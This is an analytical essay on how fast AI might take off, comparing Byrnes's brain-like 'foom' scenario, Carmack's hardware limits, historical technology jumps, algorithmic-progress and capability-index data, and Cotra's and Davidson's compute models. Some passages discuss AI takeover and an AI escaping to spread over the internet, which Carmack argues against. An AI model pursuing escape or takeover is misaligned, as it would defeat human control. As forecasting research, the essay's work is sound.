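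Christiano has since moved some way towards the other side. In what appears to be his comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raises his probability of a fast takeoff, as measured by economic doublings, from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

### A small team with very little hardware

Byrnes's scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* requires every step of the argument to hold, most of them in an extreme form. In it, a small group works on AI that learns as the brain does, but its programs are obscure and less useful than ordinary language models. Then the group gets the algorithm right, and superintelligence appears in a world that otherwise looks much like today's.

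Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a program from scratch to human level, using a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. GPT-4, the leading model of that period, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new program would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. He bases his guess mainly on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and the essay does not argue for it.

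Byrnes estimates that getting from the new kind of AI's first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of further work. For comparison, he cites AI 2027, a well-known scenario built around language models, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. His high estimate for the calendar time is two years, and at the low end a single training run might pass both points in the same week.

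The fast takeoff Byrnes expects does not depend on AI improving itself. Yudkowsky's 2013 report strongly emphasized AI becoming much better than people at AI research. Byrnes thinks that by the time an AI is that good at research, the same general competence will already have made it superhuman at everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten an already short takeoff.

Byrnes expects so little remaining work because of how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model imitates human text, which makes it useful early but, he thinks, also limits it to roughly what people already know. A brain-like program would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the work on AlphaZero went into reaching the level of a skilled person, and little more was needed to go far beyond it. Byrnes also challenges gradualists to name an obstacle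 that could keep the new AI short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, even though it could already do impressive things. He can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

An obvious objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes treats this as Christiano's kind of argument and concedes that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier. His exceptions include Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that carried a million-dollar prize and was still unsolved when he wrote. He argues that a proof can be elegant in hindsight and still take a very long time to find.

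Byrnes also predicts that people will discover the new kind of AI, and that language models will help only as search engines and software libraries do. If language models instead did much of the research, the new algorithm would arrive in a world that AI had already changed a good deal. Byrnes says he might not care about this possibility, because he worries most about what happens after the new algorithm appears. But it matters a great deal for the speed of takeoff, because the takeoff would then include the earlier period.

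### What would the first version look like?

The fullest reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* applies Christiano's point about worse versions to compute. Its writer, whom another commenter calls Ryan, argues that researchers will find an inefficient form of the new algorithm before the efficient one, and that somebody will run it on a very large cluster. Ryan expects this to happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and expects the inefficient version to automate large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine it with language models, which would blend the new method into existing trends.

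This is the obstacle Byrnes asked for. To match top experts, an early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and bringing that factor down would be slow. Meanwhile, progress would depend on how fast companies could add chips. Ryan admits that this could still be quick if the data centres built for language models were already available.

Ryan also disputes the lesson from board games. Chess and Go programs spent many years passing through the range of human ability, with help from human games and rules of thumb. Even AlphaZero needed substantially more compute to improve. Ryan estimates that each tenfold increase in compute raised its play by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human players. A player one standard deviation above the middle is better than about 84 percent of the rest. Going from skilled (2 standard deviations above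 the middle) to strongly superhuman (7.5 above) would take about 30 to 300 times the compute.

For AI that has just matched the best people, Ryan expects a lower rate of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. If that rate held throughout, the full improvement would take nearly 40,000 times the compute. A team that started with Byrnes's ten chips would need 300 chips for a thirtyfold increase, which many companies could rent, but almost 400,000 for a 40,000-fold increase, which is too many to fit in a basement.

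Another commenter argues that natural selection keeps a change only if it helps straight away, so the brain's algorithm must consist of pieces that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 such pieces, researchers who have found half of them should have something that half works. The commenter allows that one piece might still provide most of the value. Someone else in the thread replies that copying is different from evolving, because a person who takes apart a modern steam engine and rebuilds it piece by piece may find that nothing moves until the last piece goes in.

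Byrnes accepts that weak versions will come first, but claims they will be unimpressive because language models will already be able to do everything these versions can. He also doubts that mixing in imitation would help. A person who repeated whatever she heard, whether or not she understood it, would probably learn less than if she stopped to ask what it meant. Ryan answers that people clearly do learn from one another, and that developers need only find some way to use human data.

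Byrnes likens language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, though he calls the comparison imperfect. Ryan points out that those programs played quite well, so by analogy language models would first automate a substantial part of human work, and the new method would overtake the best people only after a year or two on vast amounts of hardware. The problem doesn't depend on this analogy, because the better language models become, the longer a new method can go unnoticed and the smaller the jump when it overtakes them. A leap that looks enormous within one line of research may be modest compared with the best AI of the day.

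Byrnes still holds his view. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that language models have improved through a long series of small steps largely because they depend on data and compute, and that a brain-like program wouldn't follow the same pattern. This is possible but untested, because nobody has yet built such a program.

### Carmack's short code and slow takeoff

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Carmack gave mostly hardware reasons for not expecting a fast takeoff. He thought the first human-level AGI would need thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Renting even a thousand at once was difficult at the time, and data centres take years to build. He had heard of engineers who needed a month just to correct a network's wiring.

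He also dismissed the idea that an AI might escape and spread over the internet in an instant. A computer can open new connections only at a limited rate, however clever its software is. The AI would also be suited to one particular arrangement of chips and cables, so it could not simply move somewhere else. If it ran on a million phones instead of a thousand GPUs, it might run at a thousandth of the speed and think far more slowly than a person.

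Cost would also slow its spread. Carmack imagined early AGI costing perhaps $1,000 an hour, which only a business with an important decision to make would pay. He was confident that the price would fall to about $1 an hour, but over a couple of decades.

Carmack does accept that anyone could steal a program short enough to fit on a thumb drive. But the thief would still need the right data centre and would have to educate the AI through long experience. He also told Dallas Innovates that the big laboratories could reproduce one another's work within a couple of months, because they all hire from the same pool of researchers. On the podcast he bet that clear forerunners of all the missing steps already exist somewhere in the published literature.

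These are good reasons to reject a takeover in minutes or hours, but they are weaker against a takeoff of months, and they rest on figures from 2022. In Carmack's scenario, the builders have to wait for a data centre. In Ryan's, one may already exist, and in Byrnes's, they don't need one. Carmack and Byrnes differ largely on the number of chips required, which is thousands for Carmack and ten, or perhaps one, for Byrnes, and neither number follows from the length of the code.

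Carmack has another reason to expect gradual change, which would hold however much spare hardware there was. He thinks animal and human intelligence lie on a smooth spectrum, and he expects the first AGI to be like a toddler that still needs an education, although engineers could rewind the lessons and try different ones. He also expects narrower AI to produce trillions of dollars of value before then. For these reasons, he thought in 2022 that it was too early to work on AI safety, because people would have time for the debate once they could see what they were debating.

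The table shows where the main participants stand on the five links. A dash means the person takes no clear position on that link.

| | Short program | Few insights missing | AI much weaker without them | Hardware already exists | Finder pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Byrnes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carmack | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Doubtful |
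| Ryan | Partly | No | No | Partly | – |
| Christiano | – | No | No | – | No |
| Hanson | – | No | – | – | No |

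## Has progress in AI and other technologies come in jumps?

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Byrnes argued largely from single cases, such as Bitcoin, AlphaGo and the Wright brothers' aircraft. The research group AI Impacts tried to collect enough cases to count. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to chess programs.

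### How often past technologies jumped

The researchers began with inventions that looked like jumps, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, chose one or more measures of performance for each, and gathered historical data. They then calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new data point was. In their worked example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention raises it to 800. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the invention is 95 years early.

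The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, spread over 20 of the 38 trends, and 39 of these were worth at least a century. Many came from patchy records that made the earlier trend unclear. Fourteen of the century-sized jumps clearly departed from the earlier trend, and ten events produced all 14. About a third of the trends contained at least one of these jumps, which on average accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

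The atomic bomb was among the biggest jumps. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful, which AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress. They used a newly discovered source of energy and depended on a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass of material.

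The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, raised the speed of crossing by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate, but this jump came about quite differently. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. Aircraft were improving gradually too, but their speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine flew at about 30 miles an hour, which would have been a jump of only six years if it could have made the crossing. By the time aircraft had the range, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace thinks intercontinental missiles jumped ahead in much the same way, and that someone watching the trends in rocket speed and range could have predicted the jump.

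AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so its figure of one in three is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that warship sizes had followed more closely.

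The count could also be too low, because the researchers examined some trends only over short periods and used a threshold of ten years, which is very high for a fast-moving field. Neither of the study's two AI trends had a jump that large. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, did not beat the previous two years' trend by that much, nor did any chess program between 1984 and 2018. This method would not count a jump worth three years of AI progress, even though a jump of that size would matter a great deal to anyone forecasting takeoff.

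### What AI's software gains consist of

Researchers measure software progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. If the old method takes 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach a certain accuracy in predicting text and the new one takes 10¹⁸, the gain is tenfold. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this measure to hundreds of past language models. They estimated that software had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months.

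An estimate of this kind doesn't identify the innovations responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the total from individual innovations. They took a small modern language model, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Undoing most of the improvements less than doubled the compute required. All of them together made the model 7.9 times as efficient as a typical design from before 2017, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Even after they added generous estimates from other research for improvements they had not tested, the total stayed below 100 times.

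Most of the missing gain turned out to depend on scale. Before 2017 the standard design for language was the LSTM, which reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary. The transformer replaced it and can look back directly at every earlier token. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the transformer's error fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute typically used to train a notable model in 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

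The table shows their reconstruction for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each share is a percentage of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Innovation | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer in place of LSTM | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
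| All other improvements counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a millionth of that size, the same innovations give a total gain of only about 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold improvement that a decade of Moore's law would bring, with chips doubling in power every two years.

This also makes the pace of software progress hard to state. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models, all using one modern version of the transformer. The models' efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but is always twice that of ordinary transformers. Some of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas may have been companies buying more chips, which let them get more out of the transformer, an idea from 2017.

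The reconstruction's estimate is lower than Ho and colleagues' by a factor of 6.5. Better training data could account for some of the gap, and another critic has argued that Ho and colleagues' estimate is about ten times too high. The reconstruction also has weaknesses. It extrapolates from networks with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in estimating how fast LSTMs improve would change the result a lot. Engineers have spent years learning to scale up transformers and almost no time doing the same for LSTMs, so the comparison may overstate the transformer's advantage. The analysis also stops in 2023, before the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

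### One big insight, collected over years

The transformer is probably the best example of the kind of insight Carmack and Byrnes have in mind. It takes few lines of code, and on these figures it accounts for more of the gain than everything else combined. That counts against Hanson's picture of progress through thousands of small improvements. Hanson could reply that a measure of training efficiency misses many of the small ones. For example, Gundlach and colleagues found that some changes made training much more stable but saved little compute.

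But the transformer did not make AI leap ahead in 2017. Its advantage grew with training budgets, which rose about fourfold each year. In the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that many researchers had already recognised the value of attention, the transformer's central mechanism. He also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

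An insight like this would do little for the small team in Byrnes's scenario, since it helps least where compute is scarce. Gundlach and colleagues even raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones in small experiments and better in large ones. A team with ten chips would have good reason to discard such a method. Byrnes's scenario requires an algorithm that already has an enormous advantage on very little hardware. This reconstruction includes nothing like that, though it covers only methods that the industry adopted.

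But the transformer's gain was gradual partly because the hardware needed to exploit it did not exist in 2017. If someone found an equally important scale-dependent method now, a large company could use it in its next big training run and get several years' worth of gains at once.

### A faster trend since 2024

To track ability rather than efficiency, the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The table shows the best model's score at various dates, next to the value of Epoch's trend line.

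| Date | Best model | Score | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 | 123 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 131 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 | 141 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 150 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 | 155 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 162 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 168 |

The trend consists of two straight lines. Up to early 2025, ordinary language models improved by about 6 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the best models of this kind have since improved by about 14 points a year. When the first one came out, the new line was almost 5 points above the old one, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. That is far too small to count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard. The lasting change was in the rate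 of progress. Superconductors changed in the same way after 1987, when the record temperature began rising by nearly six degrees a year instead of less than half a degree.

It is less certain how general this acceleration was. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability. On three of them, two straight lines that meet when reasoning models arrived predicted later results best, although some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. These three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training by trial and error is easiest. The fourth measure, which used unusual machine-learning puzzles and allowed only five attempts, showed no acceleration, but its data from before the break covered only about a year.

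Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is the first model to score well above the newer trend line. Its score of 174 is 6 points, or about five months, ahead of the trend, and is at the top of the range in which Epoch expected 90 percent of new record-holders to fall. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, connect this result with the current discussion about AI speeding up its own development, but point out that it is a single data point.

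The measurement is not precise to within a few points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the previous record-holder, scored 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by the time Fable 5.2 overtook it. Epoch had also just changed its statistical method. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects that the results now depend on how the method treats perfect scores, which the best models get more and more often.

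In November 2026, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist offered another explanation on their LessWrong *Shortform* page. On this account, the 2024 break was in the progress of OpenAI, whose models held the industry's record for a while afterwards. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled. Each company would then have sped up once, probably by adopting the same training methods at different times, and the whole field would only seem to have accelerated again because Anthropic took the lead. METR, an independent evaluator, instead attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to the company's use of AI in research. The public scores fit both explanations, and a few more record-holding models from different companies would help to distinguish between them.

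*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the last few years as "rapid but largely steady progress". One change of slope in 2024 and one early model in 2026 don't contradict that.

### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Mathematics seems at first to be the clearest counterexample, because AI went from failing at school math to tackling famous open problems in about two years. Patel gives most of these milestones.

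| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Models cannot reliably add four-digit numbers |
| 2024 | Models solve hardly any problems in a high-school competition |
| 2025 | AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Early 2026 | AI solves some open problems posed by Paul Erdős, possibly ones that few people had tried |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI's system solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours |
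| October 2026 | OpenAI publishes hundreds of new results |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 puts the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours |

Test scores rose just as steeply. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level problems that Epoch AI produced for OpenAI with help from university mathematicians. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent for the new model, so the test can measure almost no further improvement.

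Underlying ability appears to have risen much more evenly. Epoch's study of acceleration included an index built from several mathematics tests. Like the general index, it rose by a modest step when reasoning models arrived and then followed a straight line two to three times as steep as before. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's main index and 166 on the main index itself. If the two scales are comparable, AI's mathematical ability was only three or four months ahead of its general ability.

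Epoch's method shows how both can be true. It assumes that a model's chance of answering a question depends on the gap between the model's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, in which the chance stays close to zero while ability is well below the difficulty, rises quickly when ability is near the difficulty, and levels off near 100 percent. The table uses invented numbers, with *a* set to 1 and ability growing by 2 units every year. Its last column is for a proof that needs ten correct steps, each of the same difficulty.

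| Year | Ability minus difficulty | One question | Ten-step proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 83% |

Someone who looked only at finished proofs would see no successes for three years and then success almost everywhere by the fifth, even though the model's rate of improvement stayed the same. The same thing happens outside mathematics. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty, while the general index rose by about 7 points.

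The leap is even steeper in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof, so a developer can make many attempts and keep the one that works. If each attempt had an independent 3 percent chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 95 percent of the time. The true figure would be lower because real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, but a developer with a large budget can still solve a problem that any single attempt would probably fail to solve.

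A test consisting only of open problems shows the low end of such a curve. According to 3DM's *OpenAI强力新模型！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, Epoch and the University of Manchester gave five models 68 unsolved Erdős problems, with $300 and 72 hours for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and three more when the researchers raised the budget. The other four models solved none. The gap between two and zero need not be a difference in kind, because a model with a 1 percent chance of solving each problem would score zero about half the time.

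On this evidence, mathematics resembles the 1919 flight more than the atomic bomb. Ability grew quickly and fairly evenly, sped up once in late 2024, and during 2026 passed the level that hard open problems require. This conclusion needs some caution because the points on an index like Epoch's come from a statistical model, and a straight line on that scale could be a steep curve on another. The index also measures only success on set questions, which is just part of a mathematician's work. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. The gap between index scores and real work also appears outside mathematics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch's own tasks, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of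 the index.

Patel treats mathematics as a preview of what will happen to AI research, which also has many results that a computer can check. If that is right, a steadily rising index would give less warning than one might hope. From late 2024 to mid-2026, the record scores stayed close to a straight line. But even someone who knew that line in advance could not have predicted the Navier–Stokes result, because no one could know what score a model needed to solve a Millennium Prize problem until one had done it.

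## How much computing power does human-level AI need, and how does that set the pace?

Growth in computing power gives little warning of when human-level AI will arrive if nobody knows how much computing power such AI needs. Since the 1980s, some forecasters have tried to estimate that amount from the human brain, their only working example of human-level intelligence.

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second by scaling up from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations people understood best. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and strong AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it on time, but without producing strong AI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec later moved the date to 2040, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg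 used the same method in about 2000 and expected AGI in the late 2020s.

### How much does a brain compute?

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any intellectual task a brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The one he trusted most adds up the electrical pulses, or spikes, that brain cells (neurons) send to each other through connections called synapses.

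| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per neuron each second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes reaching synapses each second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP to model the effect of each one | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP a second for the whole brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

A computer would also have to model what determines whether each neuron fires. Allowing between 100 and a million FLOP a second for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons gives the same range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Carlsmith guessed that learning would fit within this range too, though he was unsure. He also guessed that the brain's other signals are mostly too slow or too imprecise to add much.

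Estimates scaled up from the retina vary widely. Moravec's figure for the retina implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations a second for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales by weight, number of cells or something else. Modern neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire use far more computation, and scaling up from those gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence that his main range might be too low.

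Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. Neither figure is an estimate of the minimum. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build one but not how few would do.

In 2020, a $10,000 AI chip could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so ten of them would have matched Carlsmith's central figure for about $100,000. If he was right, AI developers already had enough raw computing speed to run a mind, but they still needed enough memory and the software.

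### The biological anchors

Modern developers get that software through training, which takes far more compute than running the finished software. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains her method, which has four steps.

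1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, using several comparisons with biology (the "anchors").
2. Give each anchor a weight and combine them into one range of probabilities.
3. Project how much compute the largest training run could use in each future year, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better software.
4. For each year, work out the probability that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

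| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
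| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a brain performs in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because early machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A much lower figure would also have implied that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had a good chance of being transformative.

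Cotra gave most of the weight to the neural network anchors. They assume a model that does as much computation as a brain for each second of experience and has a typical number of parameters for a network of that size. Measured relationships between network size and training data then give the number of examples it needs. The hardest part is deciding how long an example lasts. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but a model learning to manage research projects might not get feedback on a change in its behaviour for months. Cotra called this delay the effective horizon length and considered it the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

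For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* argues that the resulting estimate may not be an upper limit, as people sometimes assume, because repeating evolution on a computer would also mean simulating the world in which the creatures evolved, which could take far more computing power.

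To estimate how much compute would be affordable, Cotra expected its price to halve about every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would grow rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the richest country's output. Software efficiency would double every two to three years. Together these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100.

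### Is biology any guide?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of mostly imaginary conversations with forecasters from Moravec onwards. He likened it to predicting that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, which is about what a brain uses. Brains and chips use energy so differently that comparing their wattage is useless for forecasting, and he thinks the same is true of comparing their computation.

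In his view, how much compute AGI needs depends on how much its builders know about making minds. The requirement falls as they learn more, but nobody can say how fast it is falling or where it stands now. Biology provides only one data point, the amount of computation evolution needed using methods very unlike an engineer's.

The brain could still provide a rough upper limit on the computing power needed. Evolution has no foresight, so engineers with as much computation as the brain might expect to do at least as well. Yudkowsky gives this argument to an imaginary Moravec and replies that, if it were right, the supercomputers of the time should have matched the agility and eyesight of spiders better than they did. Epoch AI also suggests reading Cotra's date as a soft upper bound, because training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI and someone might find a more efficient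 one.

Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because of her low estimate of software progress rather than the anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with Epoch AI's estimates for the years since 2020. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and software has become about 3.0 times as efficient each year, so effective compute has grown nearly elevenfold a year. Cotra assumed software would become only about 1.3 times as efficient each year. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were close, although she left out the growing length of training runs.

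Cotra based her estimate of software progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because she doubted that gains on such a narrow test would carry over to transformative AI. Later research found that software improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 network had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that the estimate was the part of her forecast she had researched least.

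Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. A middling estimate from the anchors for human-level AI is 10³⁵ FLOP, a trillion times as much, so the arrival date depends heavily on how fast computing power grows.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow a trillionfold | Counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Cotra's rates) | 30 years | 2050 |
| 5.7 times (the same, with software at 3.0) | 16 years | 2036 |
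| 10.7 times (Epoch AI's estimates) | 12 years | 2032 |

Faster growth also makes errors in the anchors matter less. If the true requirement is 1,000 times higher or lower than Cotra thought, the date moves by seven or eight years at her growth rate but by only three at the measured one. This partly answers Yudkowsky, because even if biology is a poor guide to how much compute AGI needs, it can still give a useful date when compute grows this fast. The new paradigm he expected has not appeared so far, though he was right that 2050 was too late.

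The measured rates of hardware and software growth are not independent. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past software gain came from methods that work better at larger scale, so if the supply of chips grew more slowly, software progress would probably slow too.

Cotra moved her own forecast earlier well before this comparison. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15 percent probability of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, with an even chance by about 2040. Her most important reason was that she had been picturing AI that could do nearly all scientific work remotely, but had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could quickly produce AI that could do the rest. Progress has since been faster than her shorter-range forecasts too, as she acknowledged in *I underestimated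 AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

### Davidson's three years

Cotra's original model ends when transformative AI becomes affordable, and it doesn't account for AI speeding up AI development. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) adds this feedback loop to estimate the length of takeoff, which it defines as the time from when AI can automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it can automate all of them.

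Davidson's answer depends heavily on how much more effective compute AI needs to do 100 percent of jobs than to do 20 percent. According to Astral Codex Ten, he estimated this gap from Cotra's work, which implied that AI able to do every job would need at most about a trillion times the compute of the models of 2022. Those models seemed far from doing 20 percent of jobs, so he divided the trillion by 1,000, leaving a gap of at most a factor of a billion.

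For the lower end, he compared more and less able people, whose brains differ by less than a factor of ten in size and number of neurons. Since many less able people could do 20 percent of jobs, this suggests a tenfold gap or less. The comparison is doubtful, though, because AI could already write better essays than many people while failing at things they find easy. He settled on a range from 10 to a billion, with the most weight around 10,000.

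The model contains two kinds of feedback. Impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs. More capable AI also does more of the research on chips and software. The second effect could be very strong, because a company with enough compute to train an AGI has enough to run a huge number of copies. Astral Codex Ten gives this example:

1. Suppose that training the first AGI takes 10³² FLOP over four months. The cluster must then perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a second.
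2. The company afterwards devotes a tenth of the cluster, or 10²⁴ FLOP a second, to software research.
3. If each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, the company can run 100 million researchers.
4. In 2020 terms, doubling software efficiency took perhaps 20,000 people two years, or 40,000 years of work. Suppose it has become 100 times harder by then, and so takes 4 million.
5. Simple division gives a doubling time of about two weeks, and the example allows a month.

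This assumes that 100 million copies can work at once without interfering with one another or waiting for chips. Davidson's full model instead reduces the benefit of adding more researchers and allows a shortage of one input to limit how much the others contribute.

Davidson ran the model many times, drawing each uncertain number from a range. In the typical result, AI goes from 20 to 100 percent of tasks in about three years. He expected superintelligence between one month and a year later. The date of full automation, around 2043, changed a good deal with the assumed compute requirement, but the acceleration was less sensitive to the model's assumptions. It disappeared if extra researchers added almost nothing, if bottlenecks were very severe, or under the model's preset of conservative assumptions.

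The table gives a simpler, illustrative calculation of how long a gap takes to close, holding each growth rate constant. The middle column assumes that hardware grows fourfold and software threefold each year, close to Epoch AI's estimates. The last column assumes that AI has doubled the pace of software research, so software makes two years' worth of gains each year and grows ninefold.

| Gap in effective compute | 2.5 times a year | 12 times a year | 36 times a year |
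|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| 10,000 | 10 years | 3.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 1 billion | 23 years | 8.3 years | 5.8 years |

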